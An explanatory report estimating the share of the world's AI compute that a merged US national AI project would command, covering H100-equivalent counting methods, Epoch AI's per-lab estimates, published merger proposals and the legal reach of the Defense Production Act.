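# How much of the world's AI compute a merged national AI project would command

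## What counts as a share of the world's AI compute?

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for training and running AI models. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's billions of internal numbers. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, produces answers for users. Both consist mostly of arithmetic that many chips can do in parallel, so a developer with more chips can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more people.

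Some people in and around the US government have proposed merging the country's leading AI developers into a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. How much this would matter depends partly on the project's share of the world's AI compute, which varies considerably with the method of counting. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI used somewhere between 9% and 15% of the world's AI compute but owned almost none.

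### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count of them to be useful. Most recent estimates instead use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's (1,979 trillion), then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a rating about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

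The unit is based on 8-bit arithmetic (numbers stored in eight binary digits) because the big labs now use it in training and inference. This choice rarely changes the ranking of chips, since halving the number of digits usually doubles the speed. Other forecasters use the same unit with a different cut-off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a published scenario of rapid AI progress, counts only chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. That threshold is just below the efficiency of the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021.

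The unit's weakness is that it reflects only the rated speed on a chip's specification sheet. A language model has to fetch its stored numbers from memory to produce each word of an answer, and a chip with slow memory spends much of that time waiting. Large models also run across many chips, so performance depends on the links between chips and on software that doesn't crash. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic usually limits speed, and less accurate for inference.

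Rated speed is only a loose measure of the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. An owner with unusually new chips therefore probably has a larger share of the world's agent-running capacity than of its H100e. Rated speed is still the best single measure available, because Epoch AI uses it to estimate chip sales, ownership and use.

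### Owner, user and location

OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Should a table of shares count those chips under OpenAI or under the companies it rents them from?

A count by owner credits rented compute to the cloud company, not to the lab renting it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses this rule. On this count OpenAI's share is close to zero, and the five US hyperscalers, the giant data center owners Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

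A count by user assigns the same chips to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts chips this way for five US frontier labs (developers of the most capable models): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The distinction also matters for labs inside large companies. Google DeepMind, for example, gets only part of Google's chips.

The third way is to count compute by the country where the data center is located, regardless of which company owns it. Epoch AI has done this using customs records and data on domestic production. Its *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, though Chinese companies own only just over 5% of the world's stock. US hyperscalers fairly often build abroad, so a count by location can't replace a count by the owner's nationality. It also doesn't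 show OpenAI's share.

The user count fits a lab merger, in which the government takes over only the compute that the frontier labs now use. The owner count fits a fleet merger, which would also take the chips of the hyperscalers and other US owners, whoever is using them. Adding the two counts would include OpenAI's rented chips twice, because they are already in the fleets of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

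Even assigning compute to its user requires judgment calls. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own machines, which might add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total. Epoch AI excludes this compute because OpenAI did not pay for the chips and probably could not have switched them to research. It includes the equivalent compute at Anthropic's cloud partners, which Anthropic pays for. Both choices seem reasonable.

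### Chips sold and chips running

The world total is uncertain because not all the chips that have been sold are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running on December 31 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, which is a fifth less. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million, or two fifths less. These reductions are large because sales are growing so fast.

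One quarter looks like the better guess for the delay between Nvidia booking a chip's sale and the chip being in use, and Epoch AI uses it as its reference case, but two quarters is also plausible. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to earning money from a chip, and by late in the year it had cut that to weeks. But Nvidia often books a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company has received anything, which makes the delay longer.

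Other published totals mostly do not conflict with the figure of 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, its first release of this data, gave "more than 15 million". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. Its growth rate of 3.3 times a year matches one that Epoch AI published earlier, so its total probably differs from 20 million because it uses earlier data that has since been revised.

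All these numbers are estimates based on company revenues, press reports and analysts' guesses at prices. For most individual chip types, Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI tracks the five largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and omits smaller ones. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, which matters little while most of the stock is under two years old.

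### From 1.9 gigawatts to a percentage

Labs seldom publish how many chips they use, but OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how to convert this capacity into H100 equivalents (H100e).

The first problem is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts refers to IT power, meaning the maximum draw of the computing equipment, or to the draw of the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, partly because the whole-site reading implies a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e. After allowing for this uncertainty, rounding and error, Epoch AI arrives at a central estimate of 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

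OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia hardware on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI adds each year resembles what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. The mix matters because newer chips do more computing per watt. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the rated speed. A megawatt therefore supports roughly 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s.

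OpenAI had both, as well as some older A100s, and its fleet averaged about 890 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI checked this against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year at the rental prices of the time. The agreement with the power-based estimate is encouraging, though the two methods were further apart for the end of 2024 (384,000 H100e from power, 506,000 from spending).

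Now divide 1.74 million by the three world totals:

| World total, end of 2025 | H100e | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 9% |
| Chips running, one quarter to install | 16 million | 11% |
| Chips running, two quarters to install | 12 million | 15% |

The 9% figure understates OpenAI's share of compute in use, because OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were in service while the world total of 20 million includes chips not yet installed. Counting only chips in service for both gives 11% to 15%, close to Epoch AI's range of 10% to 15%. Uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet matters about as much as the choice of world total. With that total fixed at 16 million, the interval for OpenAI's share is 8% to 14%.

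### Shares of power and of spending

Companies report gigawatts and dollars more often, but comparing these directly can mislead because chips vary in how much speed they deliver per watt and per dollar. The figures below come from a chip-by-chip table by Epoch AI, except for the last two columns, which are calculated from the others.

| Chip | Rated speed (H100e) | Chip power (watts) | Price | H100e per kilowatt | H100e per $10,000 |
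|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | $25,000 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | $12,000 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 400 | $12,000 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 380 | $4,100 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 400 | $15,000 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

A billion dollars bought 40,000 H100e when spent on H100s, but nearly 230,000 H100e when Google spent it on its own TPU v6e. Some of that gap arises because the H100 price includes Nvidia's profit, whereas the TPU price is only what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Even so, measuring shares by spending would greatly understate Google's share of compute. It would also overstate the shares of buyers of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls on China.

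Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI shows the same thing for whole labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute. OpenAI estimates that Anthropic ended the year with 1.4 gigawatts, or 74% of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI's central estimates, measured in H100 equivalents, put Anthropic's compute at 68% of OpenAI's. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are cheap but deliver less compute per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell, so spending understates its share of compute and gigawatts slightly overstate it. Its growth may also have come late in the year, which would raise its December capacity relative to its annual bill.

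Power figures can also mislead because the watts in the table are for the bare chip, and a working data center draws roughly twice as much per chip. Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of IT power by a world total of bare-chip power would therefore nearly double its apparent share. Rounder totals, such as the "tens of gigawatts" in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, are too vague to give a useful estimate of that share.

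### The total in 2026

By mid-2026, about 31 million H100e of chips had been sold, up from 20 million at the end of 2025. This estimate applies Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth over the year to mid-2026 to the roughly 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025. A rough check gives the same total. Sales were about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the next two quarters would add about 5 million and then a little over 6 million. Assuming the same delays as before, between 20 and 25 million of the 31 million would have been running by mid-2026. If sales held to the trend, the projected total sold by the end of September is about 39 million.

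Press coverage suggests a higher number. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites have a capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, as of July 2026. That would imply 44 million H100e in operation, well above the number of chips sold. The 12 million probably includes sites still under construction, so the 27% is calculated by dividing some future capacity by only the compute already deployed.

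Comparing figures from different dates also distorts the share. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, or 11% of the world total of 16 million at the time. Dividing the same figure by the 25 million that may have been running in mid-2026 gives 7%, although OpenAI lost no compute in between. Mismatched dates can overstate the share too. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, which would mean about 3.5 million H100e by mid-2026. That would be 22% of the December 2025 total, but 14% of the mid-2026 total.

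So the numerator and denominator need the same date. For now, that date is December 2025 for the frontier labs, because the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) end there. The matching world total is the 16 million H100e running at that time, or 12 million if installation was slow.

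## What have people in and around the US government proposed to merge?

The right count of chips for a national project depends on whose chips it would take, and the best-known proposals differ on that. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the AI labs and the cloud companies would join in one venture. In November 2024, a congressional commission asked for large government contracts with AI companies, which would leave the companies separate and mostly affect new purchases. In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, described a single project with new, heavily guarded data centers.

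None of these proposals is government policy. As of December 2026, the US government has not merged any AI labs, and none of its main AI programs or agreements would merge them.

### The commission's contracts

The first of the 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defines as AI that at least matches people in every kind of mental work. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects US security, and all 12 members approved the report.

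The recommendation is only a few lines long. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, the commission asks Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies" and to fund them. It also wants the defense secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others.

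Under the commission's proposal, the government would be a very large customer with priority over other buyers. The commission didn't propose merging the companies or taking over their chips. It also didn't say how much to spend, so the program's share of the world's AI compute would depend on how much money Congress provided. Some of that money would probably pay for chips that companies were going to buy anyway, since sales are already growing fast.

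### Aschenbrenner's joint venture

Aschenbrenner went much further in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He presents the chapter mainly as a forecast. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 officials will see that AI is about to become a decisive military technology, and the leading labs will "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" agree to merge.

He has in mind a joint venture between the government, the labs and the major cloud companies, perhaps under defense contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doubts that it will look like outright nationalization, with researchers on the military payroll. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He would also bring in allies, including Britain (for Google DeepMind, which is based there) and Japan and South Korea (for their part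 in making chips).

Aschenbrenner's proposal is a fleet merger, because the cloud companies are partners and he wants the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells). He doesn't say how much of their fleets the cloud companies would keep for ordinary customers, but he expects private firms to turn to civilian uses of the new technology once the initial danger has passed, which suggests that customers would have to wait.

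### Gladstone AI's new data centers

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how such a project might operate, based on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris are wary of existing data centers. A former special forces operator who toured a data center worth about $2 billion, housing a hyperscaler's AI chips, thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months.

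Much of the equipment inside is also hard to trust. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of the small controllers that monitor server hardware, which keep running even when the server is off. Harris and Harris conclude that a national project needs new facilities, built on remote sites at gigawatt scale with security designed in from the start. A gigawatt of IT power would run enough of Nvidia's GB200 chips to supply about 1.2 million H100e. If such a site had been running at the end of 2025, it would have held about 7% of the world's working AI compute, less than OpenAI was already using.

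Harris and Harris accept that a project starting now would have to use existing companies, staff and resources as well as the new sites. They favor a public-private partnership in which the Department of Energy, which already runs supercomputers and guards nuclear secrets, would supervise research done by the labs. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, thought officials would be bad at running frontier AI research from day to day.

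Private investors would pay for most of the project. The hyperscalers were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget, and Harris and Harris think Congress is unlikely to match that. Investors would share the profits from any model the project could safely sell, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI.

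They mention a merger of the labs only in their footnotes. The profit-sharing scheme is meant to concentrate investment in one project, and it could divide the revenue by each lab's market value at the time of "a potential merger". Some people inside the labs wanted to go further. On a lab tour during an earlier investigation, a researcher took one of the authors aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier AI research.

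### What the government has actually done

The program that officials most often compare with the Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and is building a national AI platform for scientific research. In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

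A compute credit is prepaid time on a company's chips, and the company keeps the chips. Even if the whole $2.4 billion went to compute, it would equal only about 15% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. The Genesis Mission therefore gives government scientists access to some AI compute, but it hardly changes who controls the world's supply.

Other dealings between the White House and the AI companies in 2026 also leave the labs separate. The accord of September 29 is a set of voluntary commitments. In June, officials reportedly discussed taking government stakes in AI companies, which would have made the government a shareholder but would not have combined the companies' chips. A plan to name "national champions" concerns exports rather than a merger.

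### What the Defense Production Act allows

If the companies didn't volunteer, the government's most obvious tool would be the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. AI 2027 and Epoch AI's estimate of a national project's size both assume some use of it. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls the law's potential application to AI "substantial". The Biden administration used the law's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their training runs, under a since-rescinded order.

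The power officials use most is priority, which lets the president require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes this as routine in defense procurement, including for software. If the Department of Energy placed such an order for a year's use of 500,000 chips, a cloud company would have to serve the department before its commercial customers. The department would still have to pay, because the rules normally let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its usual terms.

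The president may also require "acceptance and performance" of a contract, so the government can make a company take business it doesn't want. Some agencies believe they can order a company to supply things it doesn't normally make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, finds no clear basis for that in the law's text. The regulations also let a company refuse an order for a service it doesn't perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

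The power to allocate goes furthest. The U.S. Code authorizes the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to whatever extent he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used this power to divide the supply of aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Administrations have rarely used it since, although both Trump's and Biden's redirected medical supplies with it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

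Two other parts of the law rely on cooperation. One lets the government offer loans and purchase commitments, and even buy equipment and install it in private plants (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The government could use this power to put its own chips in a lab's data center. The other lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, which gives those companies a defense against antitrust suits. That would matter to labs that wanted to share chips or research but feared prosecution for colluding.

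### Could the DPA move cloud capacity between companies?

Suppose the government chose OpenAI to lead a national project and wanted it to have chips that Amazon rents to Anthropic. The government could place a priority order with Amazon for compute and let OpenAI's researchers use it. Amazon already sells that service, so it would have little ground for refusing, and the Defense Production Act protects suppliers from damages when obeying an order makes them break another contract. Anthropic could sue, but the law probably allows the government to do this with capacity that cloud companies already rent out.

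The government would have a harder time getting chips that a company keeps for its own products. There is no outside customer for the government to jump ahead of, and a company that has never rented out chips could say it doesn't offer that service. The government would then need the allocation power, which seems to be worded broadly enough to cover a data center but which courts have hardly examined. The Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, and it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs on that reasoning.

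Even a successful order would change only how the chips are used, not who owns them. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so the president couldn't use it to assign Anthropic's researchers to OpenAI. This makes the DPA better suited to redirecting parts of the cloud fleet than to merging the labs, whose value lies largely in their staff and unpublished methods. A lab merger would need the companies' consent or a new act of Congress.

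Most of the DPA was also set to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill to extend it. The administration was still directing DPA money to a gas pipeline in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), but this doesn't show that the powers to compel companies were still in force.

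### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its model, Claude, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic was willing to change some of its terms, but it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

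Hegseth said he would either invoke the DPA or cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would require many other Pentagon suppliers to certify that they didn't use Claude in their work. Rozenshtein pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was essential to national defense and the other that it was a danger to it. He thought the government had a plausible case for demanding Claude without the contractual limits, and a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain the model. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to any such use of the DPA. Warren said Congress had not passed it to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

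On Friday, February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, with six months for the transition. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act but didn't, so the law's reach over AI labs remained untested. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) predicted that the designation would fail in court. By October, Anthropic was contributing to the Genesis Mission.

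The government may not always back away from the DPA. Dropping Anthropic made some sense when the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, but a project that needed a company's chips would gain nothing by dropping that company. Officials also sometimes get what they want through consultation, Baker notes, because companies know the government has this power. A "voluntary" merger may come about this way.

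### Reasons to merge the labs

Supporters stress security most. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company can protect its models from a determined Chinese espionage campaign, and Harris and Harris believe China has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab already. The government could vet staff, share intelligence and guard data centers for a national project, but it could also do this for separate companies, and Harris and Harris want much of it done even if there is no national project. A merger would leave fewer places to guard, but each would be a more valuable target.

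Competition between the labs is a better reason to merge them. A lab that delays a training run to check whether its model is safe may fall behind a rival that doesn't. A single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to work on safety. Regulation or a binding agreement might achieve the same thing, but Aschenbrenner expects events to move too fast for either once AI systems are doing most AI research.

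He also argues that company executives shouldn't control what could become the most powerful military technology in the world. He thinks elected governments should command advanced AI as they command armies, within limits set by courts and legislatures.

A project could improve security, coordinate the labs and answer to elected officials using only the compute the labs already have. The rest of the country's AI compute matters if the aim is to build more powerful AI as fast as possible, which conflicts with the wish to slow down for safety.

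### Objections and the nuclear analogy

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, doubts that the government could monopolize AI as it once monopolized the atomic bomb, because AI's leading researchers, patents and investors are in the private sector. Joint ventures and profit-sharing are meant to address this problem. They do so fairly well for the labs, where a few companies would have to agree on terms, but less well for the cloud fleets, whose owners earn money from many customers who would lose service if the project took the chips.

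It is also unclear whether the government would do the job well. Aschenbrenner says he isn't confident that it would, and argues only that startups would do worse. Leaving research to the labs, as Harris and Harris suggest, would reduce the problem, but the Department of Energy would still have to judge when a model was too dangerous to build or sell.

Others distrust the comparison with nuclear weapons, which Energy Secretary Chris Wright made in February 2025 when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds one part of the analogy useful, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to a single person. But the US president alone can order a nuclear launch, which makes most Americans uncomfortable. Copying the nuclear chain of command would therefore take power from several CEOs and could give it to one president. Aschenbrenner answers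 that Congress and the courts would constrain the project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

Gibbons also points out that, unlike a bomb, an AI model can reach millions of users once its developer releases it, and some may use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A merged project could prevent this by keeping its best models secret, but it would then have fewer products to sell, which would weaken the plan to repay investors from sales.

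The ownership terms of the two projects also differ. According to an essay in CAFE, the Manhattan Project built a government-owned bomb during a war that Congress had declared. The Genesis Mission has private partners, and the terms on which they can commercialize its results were still undecided when the essay appeared. This criticism would apply more strongly to a merger, since companies could gain a protected position in the most valuable part of their industry. Harris and Harris concede that their revenue-sharing idea carries a real risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules in their own favor.

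Some critics on the left reject the idea of a race. A commentary in Common Dreams calls the belief that safety comes from outpacing rivals an "illusion". History gives this some support. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. Germany was therefore largely out of the race for most of the project.

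Harris and Harris reply that China is visibly competing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and China announced a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) in AI. They also report that none of the national security professionals they interviewed took cooperation with China seriously, for lack of trust. The model and the investment plan are good evidence that China has strong AI companies and a government willing to pay for AI infrastructure, but weaker evidence that it has a single crash program. A US merger might give China a reason to start one.

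## How much of the world's compute would a merger of the US labs command?

At the end of 2025, the five US frontier labs together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the AI compute running worldwide. A lab merger would have created a project with about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest lab. A fleet merger, which would also have included the chips of the hyperscalers and other US owners, would have held about 80% of the world's AI compute.

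The lab figures are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column shows each as a share of the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming chips took one quarter to install.

| Lab | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 7% |
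| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 4% |
| Sum | 6.127 | | 38% |

Epoch AI produces each estimate by running a simulation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs, such as how long chips take to install, from a range of plausible values. The table gives the median result, and 90% of the results fall inside the interval.

### OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic

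OpenAI's figure comes from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity it disclosed. SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis, and its parent company, SpaceX, has published details of both. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e, the first phase of Colossus 2 had another 278,000, and rented chips and smaller sites added roughly 61,000, for a total of 615,000. Epoch AI's methodology gives a higher median of 635,000, apparently because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. The difference is about 0.1% of the world's running compute.

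Anthropic's figure starts from a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives this number a wide margin of error because OpenAI may have been biased. Epoch assumes that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which supply 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which supply about 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, and multiplying that by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e. The mix of chips matters fairly little, since raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

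Amazon's data centers provide a check on Anthropic's total. Amazon built its Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and the campus held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000 more. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips, so a total above 1 million H100e is believable.

### Why DeepMind and Meta are the least certain

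Google and Meta own their chips, and there is decent evidence about how many they have. The share of each fleet that goes to the company's frontier lab is harder to estimate.

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half includes chips rented to outside customers such as Anthropic and chips that run Gemini, DeepMind's main model, for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. That comes to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

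Both percentages rest on indirect evidence. Anthropic had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference and probably sells more AI to businesses than Google does, so business use of Gemini probably took less than 1 million H100e. The main evidence for the internal half is a $16.8 billion budget line at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that consists mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in the same year, including the cost of the roughly 900,000 H100e it used for that work. Google's own chips cost it less than rented Nvidia chips cost OpenAI, so DeepMind may well have had as much compute for research as OpenAI did.

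However, Google also needs AI chips for advertising, search, maps and translation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, attributes about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement. If the cloud business takes half and DeepMind's training takes 40%, only 10% is left for everything else, including the Gemini app and advertising. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share of the fleet could be from a third to two thirds.

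DeepMind's total includes the chips used to generate the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. A government that merged the labs might leave those chips with Google, in which case the project would have somewhat less compute.

Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running. Much of this compute powers recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Early in 2025 Meta said most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business. It then hired many well-known AI researchers, and its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, promised their lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Outside analysts put the lab's share of Meta's compute at roughly half. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80%, which it calls "vibe-sy", and adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have been renting from cloud companies.

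These gaps matter less for the merged total than for a ranking of the labs. The five labs would have had 5.2 million H100e, or 32% of the compute running, if DeepMind and Meta's lab were both at the bottom of their intervals, and 7.7 million, or 48%, if both were at the top.

### Adding the five labs together

The labs' 6.1 million H100e is 31% of all the chips sold by the end of 2025. It is 38% of the chips running if installation took one quarter, or 51% if it took two.

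The 31% is too low because its world total includes chips not yet installed. The 51% is probably too high because its world total is based on a two-quarter delay, while the medians for DeepMind and Meta are based on a shorter one. With a two-quarter delay throughout, DeepMind would have had about 1.3 million H100e and Meta's lab about 0.85 million, and the five labs' share would be 47%. OpenAI's figure would also fall a little, since it would have had fewer of Nvidia's newest chips.

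The median of the combined total is about 6.2 million H100e, slightly higher than the sum of the labs' medians, because the intervals for DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta extend much further above their medians than below. If the errors in the five estimates are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the 90% interval for the total is about 5.2 to 7.5 million, or 32% to 47% of the chips running. If the errors all go the same way, the range is 4.3 to 8.8 million, or 27% to 55%. The first interval is probably more accurate, because the labs' estimates come from mostly separate evidence.

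Merging the US labs at the end of 2025 would therefore probably have brought together less than half of the world's compute. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in May 2026 from earlier and rougher estimates.

The sum must count each chip only once, even though the labs and their parent companies rent chips from each other. Epoch AI, for example, leaves the chips Google rents to Anthropic out of DeepMind's total. Such deals became much larger in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Crediting Colossus 1 to both Anthropic and SpaceXAI would count about 280,000 H100e twice. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October, which is probably another 280,000 H100e.

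A merger could extend beyond these five labs to Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models. Their efforts seem less advanced, though, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they use. Including the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could add up to 0.4 million H100e and bring the share to 41%.

### What if the project took Google and Meta whole?

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used 3.5 million H100e, or 22% of the world's running compute. The other 16 percentage points of the merged labs' share come from DeepMind and Meta's lab, which the government would have to separate from their parent companies. That could be difficult, since Google can move chips between DeepMind and its other businesses as it likes. Google could offer the project a third of its fleet and call that DeepMind's share, and outsiders would find this hard to dispute.

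Suppose the government merged the labs and took all of Google's and Meta's AI chips, including those used for advertising and cloud services. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running and Meta had 1.7 million. Adding the other three labs brings the total to 8.7 million, but this counts some chips twice because Anthropic rents chips from Google. At least 500,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e were probably Amazon's Trainium chips, which would put the overlap with Google below 700,000. The project would therefore have had between 8 and 8.7 million H100e, or 50% to 54% of the world's running AI compute.

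### The hyperscalers' fleets

The five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14.2 million of the 20 million H100e sold. Google had 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, which leaves about 6.9 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

These ownership figures count chips sold, so they need a small adjustment before they can be compared with the labs' 38%. The hyperscalers' share had been rising by just over one percentage point a quarter, so assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the hyperscalers owned about 70% of the running chips, or 11.2 million H100e.

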